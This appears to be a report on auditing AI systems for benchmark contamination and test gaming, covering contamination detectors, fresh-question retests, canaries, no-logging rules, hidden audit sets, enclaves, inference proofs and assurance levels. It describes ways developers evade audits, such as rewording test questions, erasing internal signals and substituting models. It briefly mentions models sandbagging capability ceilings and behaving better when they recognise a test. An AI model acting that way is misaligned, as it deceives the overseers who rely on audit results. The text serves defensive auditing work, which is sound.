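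Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the published order of the questions with other orders. If a test owner shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never saw the file has no reason to favour that order. The test works like this:

1. Divide the published list into groups, such as 50 groups of 20 questions.
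2. Calculate the log-likelihood of each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each group many times, and calculate the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value to get a difference *s* for each group.
5. Test whether the average difference is above zero, using *t* = mean(*s*) / (SD(*s*)/√*r*), where SD is the standard deviation and *r* is the number of groups.

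If the average difference across 50 groups is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 2, *t* is about 2.1. A model that had never seen the file would produce a value that high about 2 percent of the time.

The auditor can choose the false-alarm rate in advance, which is rare among these methods. That rate no longer holds if the questions are numbered, sorted or duplicated, because even a model that never saw the questions may then assign a higher probability to the published order. Oren and colleagues suspected this problem in at least 14 of the subject files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They excluded files that the method flagged for models that could not have seen them.

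To measure how often their method misses contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. The method works only if the questions appear together in their original order, so a developer could evade it by shuffling or rewording them before training. Oren and colleagues also checked five existing models and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline after they corrected for the number of tests they had run.

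Other likelihood tests compare the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has certainly not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 checks (60 percent). The best method worked well when the unseen questions came from the same source as the suspect ones. When they didn't, differences in style produced false signs of training. Another method generated its own comparison text, but a typical benchmark was too small for it to do this well.

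The remaining method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model another question from the same test reduces its confidence. In one group of 32 checks, CoDeC flagged every dataset, whether or not the model had trained on it, so it was right half the time. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are a better basis for trusting a score.

Nor does a negative result mean much unless the auditor knows how much contamination the test could have detected. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a way to estimate this. Let *e* be the gap between a detector's average results on seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations, and let *m* be the number of questions. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, the smallest detectable share of exposed questions is about

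2.49 / (*e* × √*m*)

They estimated the gap for four kinds of exposure by training a small model on each selected question four times. The last column applies their formula to a test of 1,000 questions:

| What the model saw | Gap in standard deviations | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 8% |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 11% |
| Questions with their words shuffled | 0.44 | 18% |
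| Answers alone | About 0 | None |

If a supplier had trained on paraphrases of 50 of the hospital's 1,000 questions, this audit would probably find nothing. The formula also overestimates the chance of detection for small samples. In nine trials where it predicted an 80 percent chance, the real chance was between 1 and 74 percent. Estimating *e* requires questions that the model is known to have seen and others it is known not to have seen, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has.

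Methods for detecting contamination often rely on unchecked assumptions. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection, tested some of these assumptions, and showed that several can be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends that an audit record what kind of contamination the auditor looked for, how they calibrated the detector, and how often it raises false alarms.

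### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the developer reinforces those that earn a reward, for example by reaching the right final answer. This need not make the solution stored in the dataset any more probable, so a likelihood test has little to detect. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing on questions a model had practised in this way.

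Their own method relies on the training's tendency to fix a model on one way of solving a question it has practised. The auditor asks the model to solve the question, then shows it its solution and asks for a different one. At each step of both solutions, the auditor calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next fragment. If the two entropy patterns are very similar, the model probably used the same approach both times. The method clearly outperformed the older detectors, but a question with only one sensible solution could cause a false alarm.

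Auditors with access to a model's internal activity can also look for signs of tuning there. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) removes key information from a question and measures how much the internal activity changes, compared with the change for similar questions. On the model where it worked best, the method caught 46 percent of the problems the model had practised and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. The practised problems came from training collections and the others from the 2026 AIME, so part of the measured difference may come from the problems themselves rather than from practice.

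Even if those rates are right, a flag on a single question is too weak to prove that the question leaked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions had leaked. The method would flag about 46 leaked questions and 45 clean ones. The total of 91 flags would be more informative, since a model that had seen none of the questions would produce about 50, but only if the auditor could be sure that the 5 percent rate applied to that test.

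A determined developer could also hide this kind of evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026), which presents another test of a model's internal activity, warns that a developer can erase the signal from that activity and keep most of the benefit of the tuning. The test also needs a matched set of unseen questions, which most benchmarks lack. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors and found that many performed near chance.

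### Comparing public and fresh questions

The hospital mainly wants to know whether a supplier's score would hold for other questions. It can find out by giving the model new questions of the same difficulty, and it doesn't need to see the training data or the model's probabilities to do this.

The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K's. To check that the two sets were alike, they showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new problem 22 percent of the time, against 20 percent by guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1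 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, and several model families showed a drop at nearly every size. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, but the researchers think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Models whose scores dropped could still reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 percent lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

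For the medicines chatbot, suppose a system gives safe answers to 93 percent of 1,000 public questions and 89 percent of 1,000 fresh ones. The gap is 4 points, and its standard error is

√(0.93 × 0.07/1000 + 0.89 × 0.11/1000) ≈ 0.0128

or about 1.3 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a *z*-score of about 3.1. If the sets were equally difficult and the system did equally well on both, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 1,000 tests.

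But the fresh questions may be harder. Suppose reference models that never saw the public questions also drop, by 2 points, with a similar standard error. The excess drop is then 2 points, and its standard error rises to about 1.8 points (0.0128 × √2). The *z*-score falls to about 1.1, which is weak evidence of tuning, because chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about 13 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true excess of 2 points, the hospital would need about 5,000 questions in each set.

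Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turn this correction into a general method. They run about 20 reference models on the original test and on a comparison test, and fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its comparison score. The excess is

*δ* = actual original score − predicted original score

In the researchers' illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the comparison test, which corresponds to 37 percent on the harder original. If it actually scores 72 percent on the original, the excess is 35 points. They estimate the margin of error by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models.

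Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by this effect rather than by what was in the training data, so their definition covers a supplier that never trained on the test questions but chose between versions of its model by their test scores. In an experiment with 61 deliberately contaminated models, comparing scores on the original questions with scores on new questions of the same type detected 98 percent. Comparing with reworded versions of the original questions detected 89 percent of the 46 models trained on the exact wording.

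The comparison test has to be similar in form as well as subject. Phi-2's score on GSM8K appeared to be inflated by 39 points when the comparison was MathQA, another mathematics test. The researchers suspect the difference in format caused this, because MathQA made the model choose an answer immediately, while GSM8K let it write out its working. ConStat also compares a model with other models, so it would not detect tuning if every supplier had tuned its system to the same extent.

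New questions of exactly the same type can hide tuning as well. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Its score rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them would show no gap. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles did not rise, which suggests that it had learned the style of MuSR and not how to reason better. That set is a poor check, though, because Olmo 3 scores little better than chance on it. The hospital could guard against this by including some real patients' questions, in their own words, among the new ones.

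Under a capability ceiling, the auditor should look for the opposite gap. A model trained to fail the known virology problems might solve 50 percent of those and 65 percent of fresh ones.

### What would count as proof in a dispute

If the hospital accuses a supplier of cheating, it has to prove more than an unusual result. Even finding test material in a model's training data does not prove that the supplier put it there deliberately. In OpenAI's study, models from three competing companies could recite repairs from the same public projects, as one would expect if all three had collected public code in the ordinary way. Exposure to the questions also does not always raise a score measurably, since a strong model may have been able to answer them anyway.

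When an unreliable detector flags a supplier, cheating may be only slightly more likely than not. Suppose one supplier in ten trains on the test, and a detector catches 60 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest suppliers. Out of 1,000 suppliers, it would flag 60 guilty and 45 innocent ones, so a flagged supplier would be guilty about 57 percent of the time. A supplier that wasn't flagged would still have about a 4.5 percent chance of being guilty, compared with 10 percent before the detector was used.

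The real false-alarm rate is usually unknown. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser would have to show how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data. Nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model for this, and outsiders don't know what else was in its training data. Comparing the disputed data with newer text doesn't solve the problem, because newer text differs in other ways, such as the events it mentions.

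Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor presenting such evidence to a judge or jury. They found that detectors often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data. The accused company could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor. A medicines supplier, for example, could show that the detector also flagged questions the hospital wrote last week.

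Evidence is much stronger if the test owner made a random choice before the model was trained. Suppose the hospital adds a random nine-digit number to its question file. To check whether a supplier's model was trained on the file, an auditor can compare the probability the model gives to the real number with the probabilities it gives to other possible numbers. If there are *N* equally likely numbers and the auditor accuses the supplier only when the real one ranks among the top *k*, the chance of accusing an innocent supplier is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 numbers, an innocent supplier's model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the real one first. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks, which are statistical patterns that an owner adds to its text, and long passages that a model can recite word for word.

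The hospital could apply the same principle without access to the model's probabilities by adding 20 unscored four-choice questions about invented drugs and picking the "correct" choice for each at random. A chatbot that hadn't been trained on the test would match about five of those choices on average, however it answered, and its chance of matching 15 or more would be about 1 in 260,000. A supplier that spotted these questions could remove them before training, so a failure to match the choices wouldn't prove that the chatbot hadn't been trained on the rest of the test.

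Even a perfect match would prove only that the file, or a copy of it, had reached the model. To show intent, the hospital would also need evidence from the supplier's records, such as repeated copies of the questions in the fine-tuning data or an attempt to remove the hospital's markers.

### Shifting the burden of proof or voiding the score

One response is to make the supplier prove that it did not tune its system to the test. The supplier has the training records, so it can investigate more easily than the hospital can. But no supplier can vouch for every web page used in pretraining, so a strict burden of proof would penalize honest suppliers, especially small ones, for lacking evidence they never had.

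A narrower duty would be fairer. Once the hospital has found a suspicious result, the supplier would have to explain the result as far as it can, using the records that the sample contract already requires it to keep and open to an expert.

Alternatively, a contract can void the suspicious score and require a new test on fresh questions, without anyone having to decide whether the supplier cheated. Weak evidence is enough for this because the consequences of a mistake are small. If the trigger is a gap that chance would produce 5 percent of the time, about one honest supplier in 20 will have to take an unnecessary test. The hospital could pay for the new test if the supplier passes.

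A new test also shows more directly whether the system meets the hospital's standard. In the worked example, the evidence of tuning was weak, but the system gave safe answers to only 89 percent of the new questions. Even if the hospital lowered its pass mark from 91.9 to 89.9 percent because those questions were 2 points harder, the system would fail, so the hospital could reject it without accusing the supplier of anything.

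A new test alone would not deter cheating, so a contract should use two standards of proof. A statistical gap should be enough to void the score, but repayment or a ban should require strong evidence that the questions reached the model and evidence that the supplier knew.

A capability ceiling needs a different rule, because the developer benefits from voiding a high score. A developer whose model solved 63 percent of the virology problems, above the ceiling of 60, could blame leaked questions and ask for a retest. The developer should have to produce the evidence of contamination, and the extra duties should apply until a new test shows that the model is below the ceiling. Otherwise, a developer could postpone a security review by claiming that its training data was contaminated.

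## Keeping the developer from interfering with the test run

A retest on fresh questions proves little if the developer can interfere while the test is running. When the hospital's tester sends 1,000 questions to a chatbot on the supplier's servers, the supplier can read them. It can save them for training, answer them more carefully than patients' questions, or answer them with a different model from the one it sells.

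*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for running a different model from the one advertised, whether deliberately or by accident. It gives the example of a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion parameters and runs one with 8 billion. Providers normally do this to save money at their customers' expense. A supplier that has to reach a minimum score could run the better model for the auditor and the cheaper one for everyone else.

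### EU rules on access and logging

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may test a general-purpose model itself if it has not gathered enough information to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API, which lets other programs use the model, or through further means such as the source code. The request must state the fines for failing to provide access.

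Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also set a deadline and a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to finish the test.

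The Commission may require the provider to turn off any logging that could record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. A provider could dispute how much is necessary, for example by insisting that it needs some logs to detect hackers. If the Commission instead obtained the weights and ran the model on its own computers, the provider would never receive the questions. But the access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, so the Commission would have to explain why an API was not enough.

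The Code of Practice has a similar rule for outside evaluators. In Appendix 3.5, Samwald and colleagues bar signatories from storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This ban applies automatically, whereas the Commission has to request one for its own tests. However, the Code is voluntary, and a developer that uses the exemption for similarly safe models may not have any external evaluators.

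Neither provision sets out a way to check compliance. An inspector with an employee's access could review the logging settings, send a harmless question containing a random marker, and search the provider's systems for the marker. But copies can end up in error reports, abuse filters and backups, so a search that finds nothing proves little. The tester could also put random numbers in the real questions and check whether later models assign those numbers unusually high probabilities, as the hospital could with its question file. That might reveal that a model was trained on recorded questions, but not that an engineer had read them.

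*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that test questions can still leak by accident under no-logging contracts and systems. Turning off logs also removes records that might show which model gave the answers, so the tester should keep its own timestamped copy of every question and answer. A provider doesn't need logs to treat an auditor differently. Meta, for example, did so by working out what Japanese regulators were likely to search for.

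### How little an ordinary audit catches

As Godinot and colleagues calculate, changing two yes-or-no answers in a fairness audit of 400 people can hide one percentage point of excess disparity. The auditor can try to catch this with check queries, which are questions whose true answer from the deployed system it already knows, perhaps because it asked them through an ordinary customer's account. A different answer during the audit reveals the manipulation. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor has *k* check queries that each go unrecognised with probability *q*, the chance of catching the provider is about

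1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

If the provider changes two of 400 answers and can't recognise any of the auditor's 50 check queries, the chance of detecting at least one change is 1 − (1 − 2/400)^50, or about 22 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the auditor would need to know more than three-quarters of the answers beforehand, which would make the audit largely unnecessary.

### Hiding the audit questions in a larger set

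Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will count, without knowing which ones matter. Their protocol works like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, such as 2,000 people. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The provider runs its system on the whole set and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that doesn't reveal the answers but lets the auditor detect later changes to the table.
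3. The auditor secretly picks 400 of the 2,000 at random and adds its check queries.
4. The auditor fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a method of reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
5. The auditor verifies the answers against the digest, looks for altered check queries, and calculates the disparity.

The retrieval step uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose a table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the provider, which multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results. The zeros cancel every answer except the third. The provider does the same calculation whichever answer the auditor wants, so it learns nothing from the request.

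The main theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for a dishonest provider to pass reliably. Let *d* be the true disparity in the candidate set, *ε* the permitted disparity, and *δ* the chance of failure the provider accepts. If the smaller group has *N* people in the candidate set and *n* in the hidden audit set, the provider can pass with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* by making

(*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*)) × *N*

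suitable changes, rounded up. Each change reduces the disparity by at most 1/*N*. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because the hidden sample might, by bad luck, show more disparity than the whole set does.

With 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, a hidden audit of 400, one excess percentage point and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives 220 changed answers, or 11 percent of the total instead of 0.5 percent. Fifty perfectly disguised check queries would almost certainly detect this many changes.

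This comparison makes the protocol look more protective than it is. The safety margin in the example is about 21 percentage points, so the provider can build it in only if the regulator permits at least that much disparity, which would be very lenient. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. A provider willing to fail about half the time could remove just the excess point by changing ten answers. That is again 0.5 percent of 2,000, and 50 check queries would catch the tampering only about 22 percent of the time. Much of the protection therefore depends on the provider wanting to be sure of passing, and a rule that allowed several retakes would weaken it.

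Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming that the provider wanted to hide half of the true disparity. Three of the results, for 50 check queries that each had an 80 percent chance of going unrecognised, show the range:

| What the system predicts | Groups compared | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race | 68% | 90% |
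| Whether a borrower will default | Gender | 20% | 36% |
| Whether a post is hate speech | Language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases. But in all seven cases, the permitted disparity was too small to allow the provider's full safety margin, so the calculation assumes the provider removes the disparity completely. To do that, it changes about twice the share of answers that it would in the ordinary audit. A bolder provider would change fewer. The hate-speech result is poor because the disparity was small and the smaller group made up only 8 percent of the data.

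Retrieving an entry takes little time. It took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte table, which has room for a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. These times exclude preparing the table. The provider also has to run its system on 2,000 cases instead of 400.

### From yes-or-no answers to a chatbot

The same reasoning can apply to other measures if one altered answer can change the result only by a known amount. It applies to the hospital's score because each of the 1,000 answers is worth 0.1 percentage points. But Godinot and colleagues tested only yes-or-no classifiers, and a chatbot is harder to audit this way.

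A chatbot rarely words an answer the same way twice, so a different answer to a check query doesn't prove that the supplier interfered. The tester could send each check query to the public service 20 times and compare how often the answers are safe, but pharmacists would have to grade all the answers.

Hiding the hospital's 1,000 questions among 10,000 would also expose all 10,000 to the supplier in one test, and the hospital would then have to replace them all. A supplier whose chatbot answered 89 percent safely would need to improve about 290 of the 10,000 answers, plus a safety margin, to have an even chance of reaching 91.9 percent. At 15 minutes each, a pharmacist could rewrite 290 answers in about 73 hours. A stronger model could answer all 10,000 with far less effort.

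A service that could process encrypted questions would avoid the shared set. Godinot and colleagues consider this a stronger alternative but too restrictive for now, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

### Fixing the test and the model in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to create a different file with the same fingerprint. A test owner can therefore publish the fingerprint of its secret questions before a test and release the questions later, so that anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends this for an encrypted archive of test tasks.

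A plain fingerprint may not keep a short or predictable file secret, because someone could fingerprint likely guesses until one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain and revealing their contents later. In its pilot study, language models acting as judges changed some of their scores after the reveal, which is a reason to collect scores beforehand.

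The supplier should commit to its finished model before it sees any test questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) simulated a provider that knew the audit data in advance and designed its training data around them. A model trained normally on those data was over 99 percent accurate in the audit but less than 30 percent accurate on fresh cases from the same source. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

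The cryptography worked correctly, since the provider had committed to the model that passed. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine recent certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The hospital can avoid the problem by publishing the fingerprint of its question bank, then waiting for the supplier to publish the fingerprint of its finished system before drawing the questions.

### Running the test in secure hardware

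A published fingerprint doesn't show which model is running on the supplier's servers. To check that, the hospital could use an enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip contains a secret key, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The chip uses the secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, producing a statement called an attestation. The hospital and the supplier each check the attestation, then the hospital uploads the questions and the supplier uploads the model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

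*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. It links the score to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the test program, and publishes all of these in a public log. In this design, customers also use the model inside an enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the audited model's. Each answer comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

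The prototype used ordinary processors and produced only 1.84 tokens (fragments of text) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor outside an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a set of exam questions, compared with 58.9 percent for the original. An attestation can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two would get the same score. With a threshold of 55 percent, the original would be above it and the compressed version below.

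Trask and colleagues used a newer graphics processor with its own enclave, for which they cite an overhead of less than 5 percent. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on AILuminate prompts from the reserve that no model had seen. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first test of its kind to keep both a leading company's model and another organisation's questions secret.

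The protection works only if the software in the enclave does not send the questions out. Each side is meant to show the other its code, or limit any hidden parts to an approved list of harmless operations. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this condition would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect.

The usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break them, is weaker here because Google developed the model, owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation. A regulator would do better to use a cloud that the developer doesn't own. It would still have to trust the chip manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Their method also needs further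 work before it can handle the largest models, which run on many processors at once.

### Proving which model gave the answers

A supplier can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model or trusting a chip manufacturer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for language models. The auditor knows the model's architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the claimed result. The proof shows that the committed weights produce that result without revealing them.

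Such a proof can cover a score only if a program can calculate the score. For the medicines chatbot, the supplier would prove that the committed model gave each answer, and pharmacists would grade the answers as before. The supplier needs the questions to produce the proofs, so this method doesn't keep the questions secret.

Speed used to be the main obstacle. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of that length would take one graphics processor 26 hours and cost the hospital about $64, far less than paying pharmacists to grade them.

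But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has worked on a model with 400 billion parameters. However, according to Solberg, each of its proofs normally checks only one token of a reply.

Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary calculations round slightly differently from one run to the next. For one model, Sable's version gave the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. A supplier would therefore have to sell the whole-number version for the proof to apply to its product.

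### Checking the model that customers get

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the whole-number version by proving random samples of the calculations behind each ordinary response. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, the chance that all *k* samples miss it is (1 − *σ*)^*k*. By default, the system is designed to catch providers only when at least half of the work is wrong, so a provider could skip just under half of it every time. Lowering the limit to 10 percent would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is still experimental, and one proof for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

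An auditor that has the weights of the advertised model can look for signs of a substituted model using only the text of the responses. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by measuring how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all their responses together, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the responses that remain very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain.

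On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. When another model wrote 10 percent of the responses, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took up to eight minutes of computing. But the method can miss a closely related model. In one setting, it never detected a substitute that was the previous version of the same model, even with 400 requests.

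The hospital doesn't have its supplier's weights, but it can run a disguised test by sending a second random sample from the question bank through ordinary patient accounts over several weeks. Suppose the chatbot gave 925 safe answers out of 1,000 in the official test and 885 in the disguised one. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about once in 900 tests, so the supplier has probably either given the tester special treatment or changed the system without the retest the contract requires. The disguised test doubles the cost of grading and uses up another 1,000 questions, so the hospital might save it for occasional spot checks.

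### What each safeguard leaves open

None of these safeguards prevents a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it without its developer's help. A disguised test comes closest, because its questions reach the model in the same way as patients' questions.

| Safeguard | Recording the questions | Treating the auditor differently | Using another model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
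| Ban on logging | Forbids it | No protection | No protection | Secret or accidental copies |
| Running the weights on the regulator's own computers | Prevents it | Prevents it during the test | Customers may still get another model | The provider could hand over the wrong weights |
| Hidden audit set with check queries | No protection, and exposes more questions | More likely to catch altered answers | Catches it only if the check answers differ | A provider that improves the whole candidate set or risks failing |
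| Published fingerprints | No protection | No protection | Helps only if someone can check the running model | A provider that knew the questions before it committed |
| Secure hardware | Prevents it if the code sends nothing out | Prevents it during the test | Prevents it if customers also use an enclave | Flaws in the chip and code that nobody outside has inspected |
| Proofs of each answer | No protection | Exposes answers from outside the committed model | Exposes it wherever customers also get proofs | The proof may cover a different version from the one on sale |
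| Text-based identity check | No protection | No protection if the auditor's requests are recognisable | Often detects it | Close relatives of the advertised model, and closed models |
| Disguised retest | The supplier can record questions but can't easily pick them out | Reveals a large difference | Reveals it if the answers are less safe | Small differences, and the cost of grading |

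## When buyers, insurers and regulators can rely on an audit result

The hospital group can insist on safeguards like these because it writes the contract and pays for the test. Most others who rely on an audit see only the result. Suppose a small rural hospital is considering the same medicines chatbot in December. The vendor sends it an outside auditor's certificate from June, when the chatbot gave 930 safe answers out of 1,000. The vendor has updated the system twice since then.

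A score of 930 is good evidence that the June system answered at least 90 percent of such questions safely. To rely on it in December, the rural hospital needs to know that:

- the auditor tested the system now on sale
- the auditor was independent and had enough access
- the test suits the hospital's purpose
- the result is still current
- the auditor disclosed the limits of its work and anything the vendor removed
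- someone will answer for a mistake

### Whether the certificate covers the product on sale

An audit can be right about the system the auditor examined and still mislead a buyer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. The paper proposes how to audit the leading AI companies and has contributors from AVERI and more than 20 other organisations.

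Developers run many systems at once, including cheaper versions, internal tools and models adapted for particular customers, sometimes with different safeguards. An auditor who examines only the safest one may miss a riskier one. A system built on the same model can also behave differently after the vendor changes a filter, adds a search tool or sends some users' questions to another model.

The rural hospital should therefore check that the certificate gives the details listed in Schedule A of the sample contract, and that those details match its order. Technical checks of a model's identity help only if someone has also run them on the service the hospital will receive.

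Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a vendor that builds on another company's model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. A test of the vendor's answers about medicines could be sound without that second audit, but a claim that nobody can steal patients' data from the service would need it.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, and a buyer can't tell how deep one went from the word "audited". Financial auditors deal with this by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose:

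| Level | Length and estimated cost | What an outsider could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests and a review of documents revealed no glaring problem in one system | The company's statements may be false, and the system may have abilities that are harder to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company followed its own rules in the areas examined, and the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
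| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. One sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence" that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor may have lacked the time or skill to find out whether it can, but a reader could easily conclude that it can't. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for sandbagging and interviews staff, so it can catch a company that reports only its best results. An auditor can rule out most deliberate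 concealment only at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. Their cost estimates are rough, but even the lowest is far more than a rural hospital would spend on one chatbot. The hospital will have to share the cost with other buyers or use an audit that someone else has paid for.

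The level a buyer, insurer or regulator needs depends on what it would lose if the result were wrong. A hospital that can switch off a chatbot the same day may accept AAL-1. An insurer that covers 100 hospitals with the same chatbot can't spread its risk in the usual way, because one mistaken audit would affect all 100 policies. A regulator that wants to know whether a company is hiding a dangerous model can learn almost nothing from AAL-1, since at that level the auditor doesn't look for other models.

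### Who chooses the auditor and controls its access

Under the European Union's rules for testing general-purpose models, a public authority, the European Commission, chooses the outside expert. Article 3 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had over at least the previous 12 months with AI providers, including competitors of the provider whose model is being tested. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The expert must declare its interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

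The provider may object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, if new ties cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Under Article 4, the Commission finds experts through an open call or a procurement procedure. It can draw up a standing list from the open call, and it can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly.

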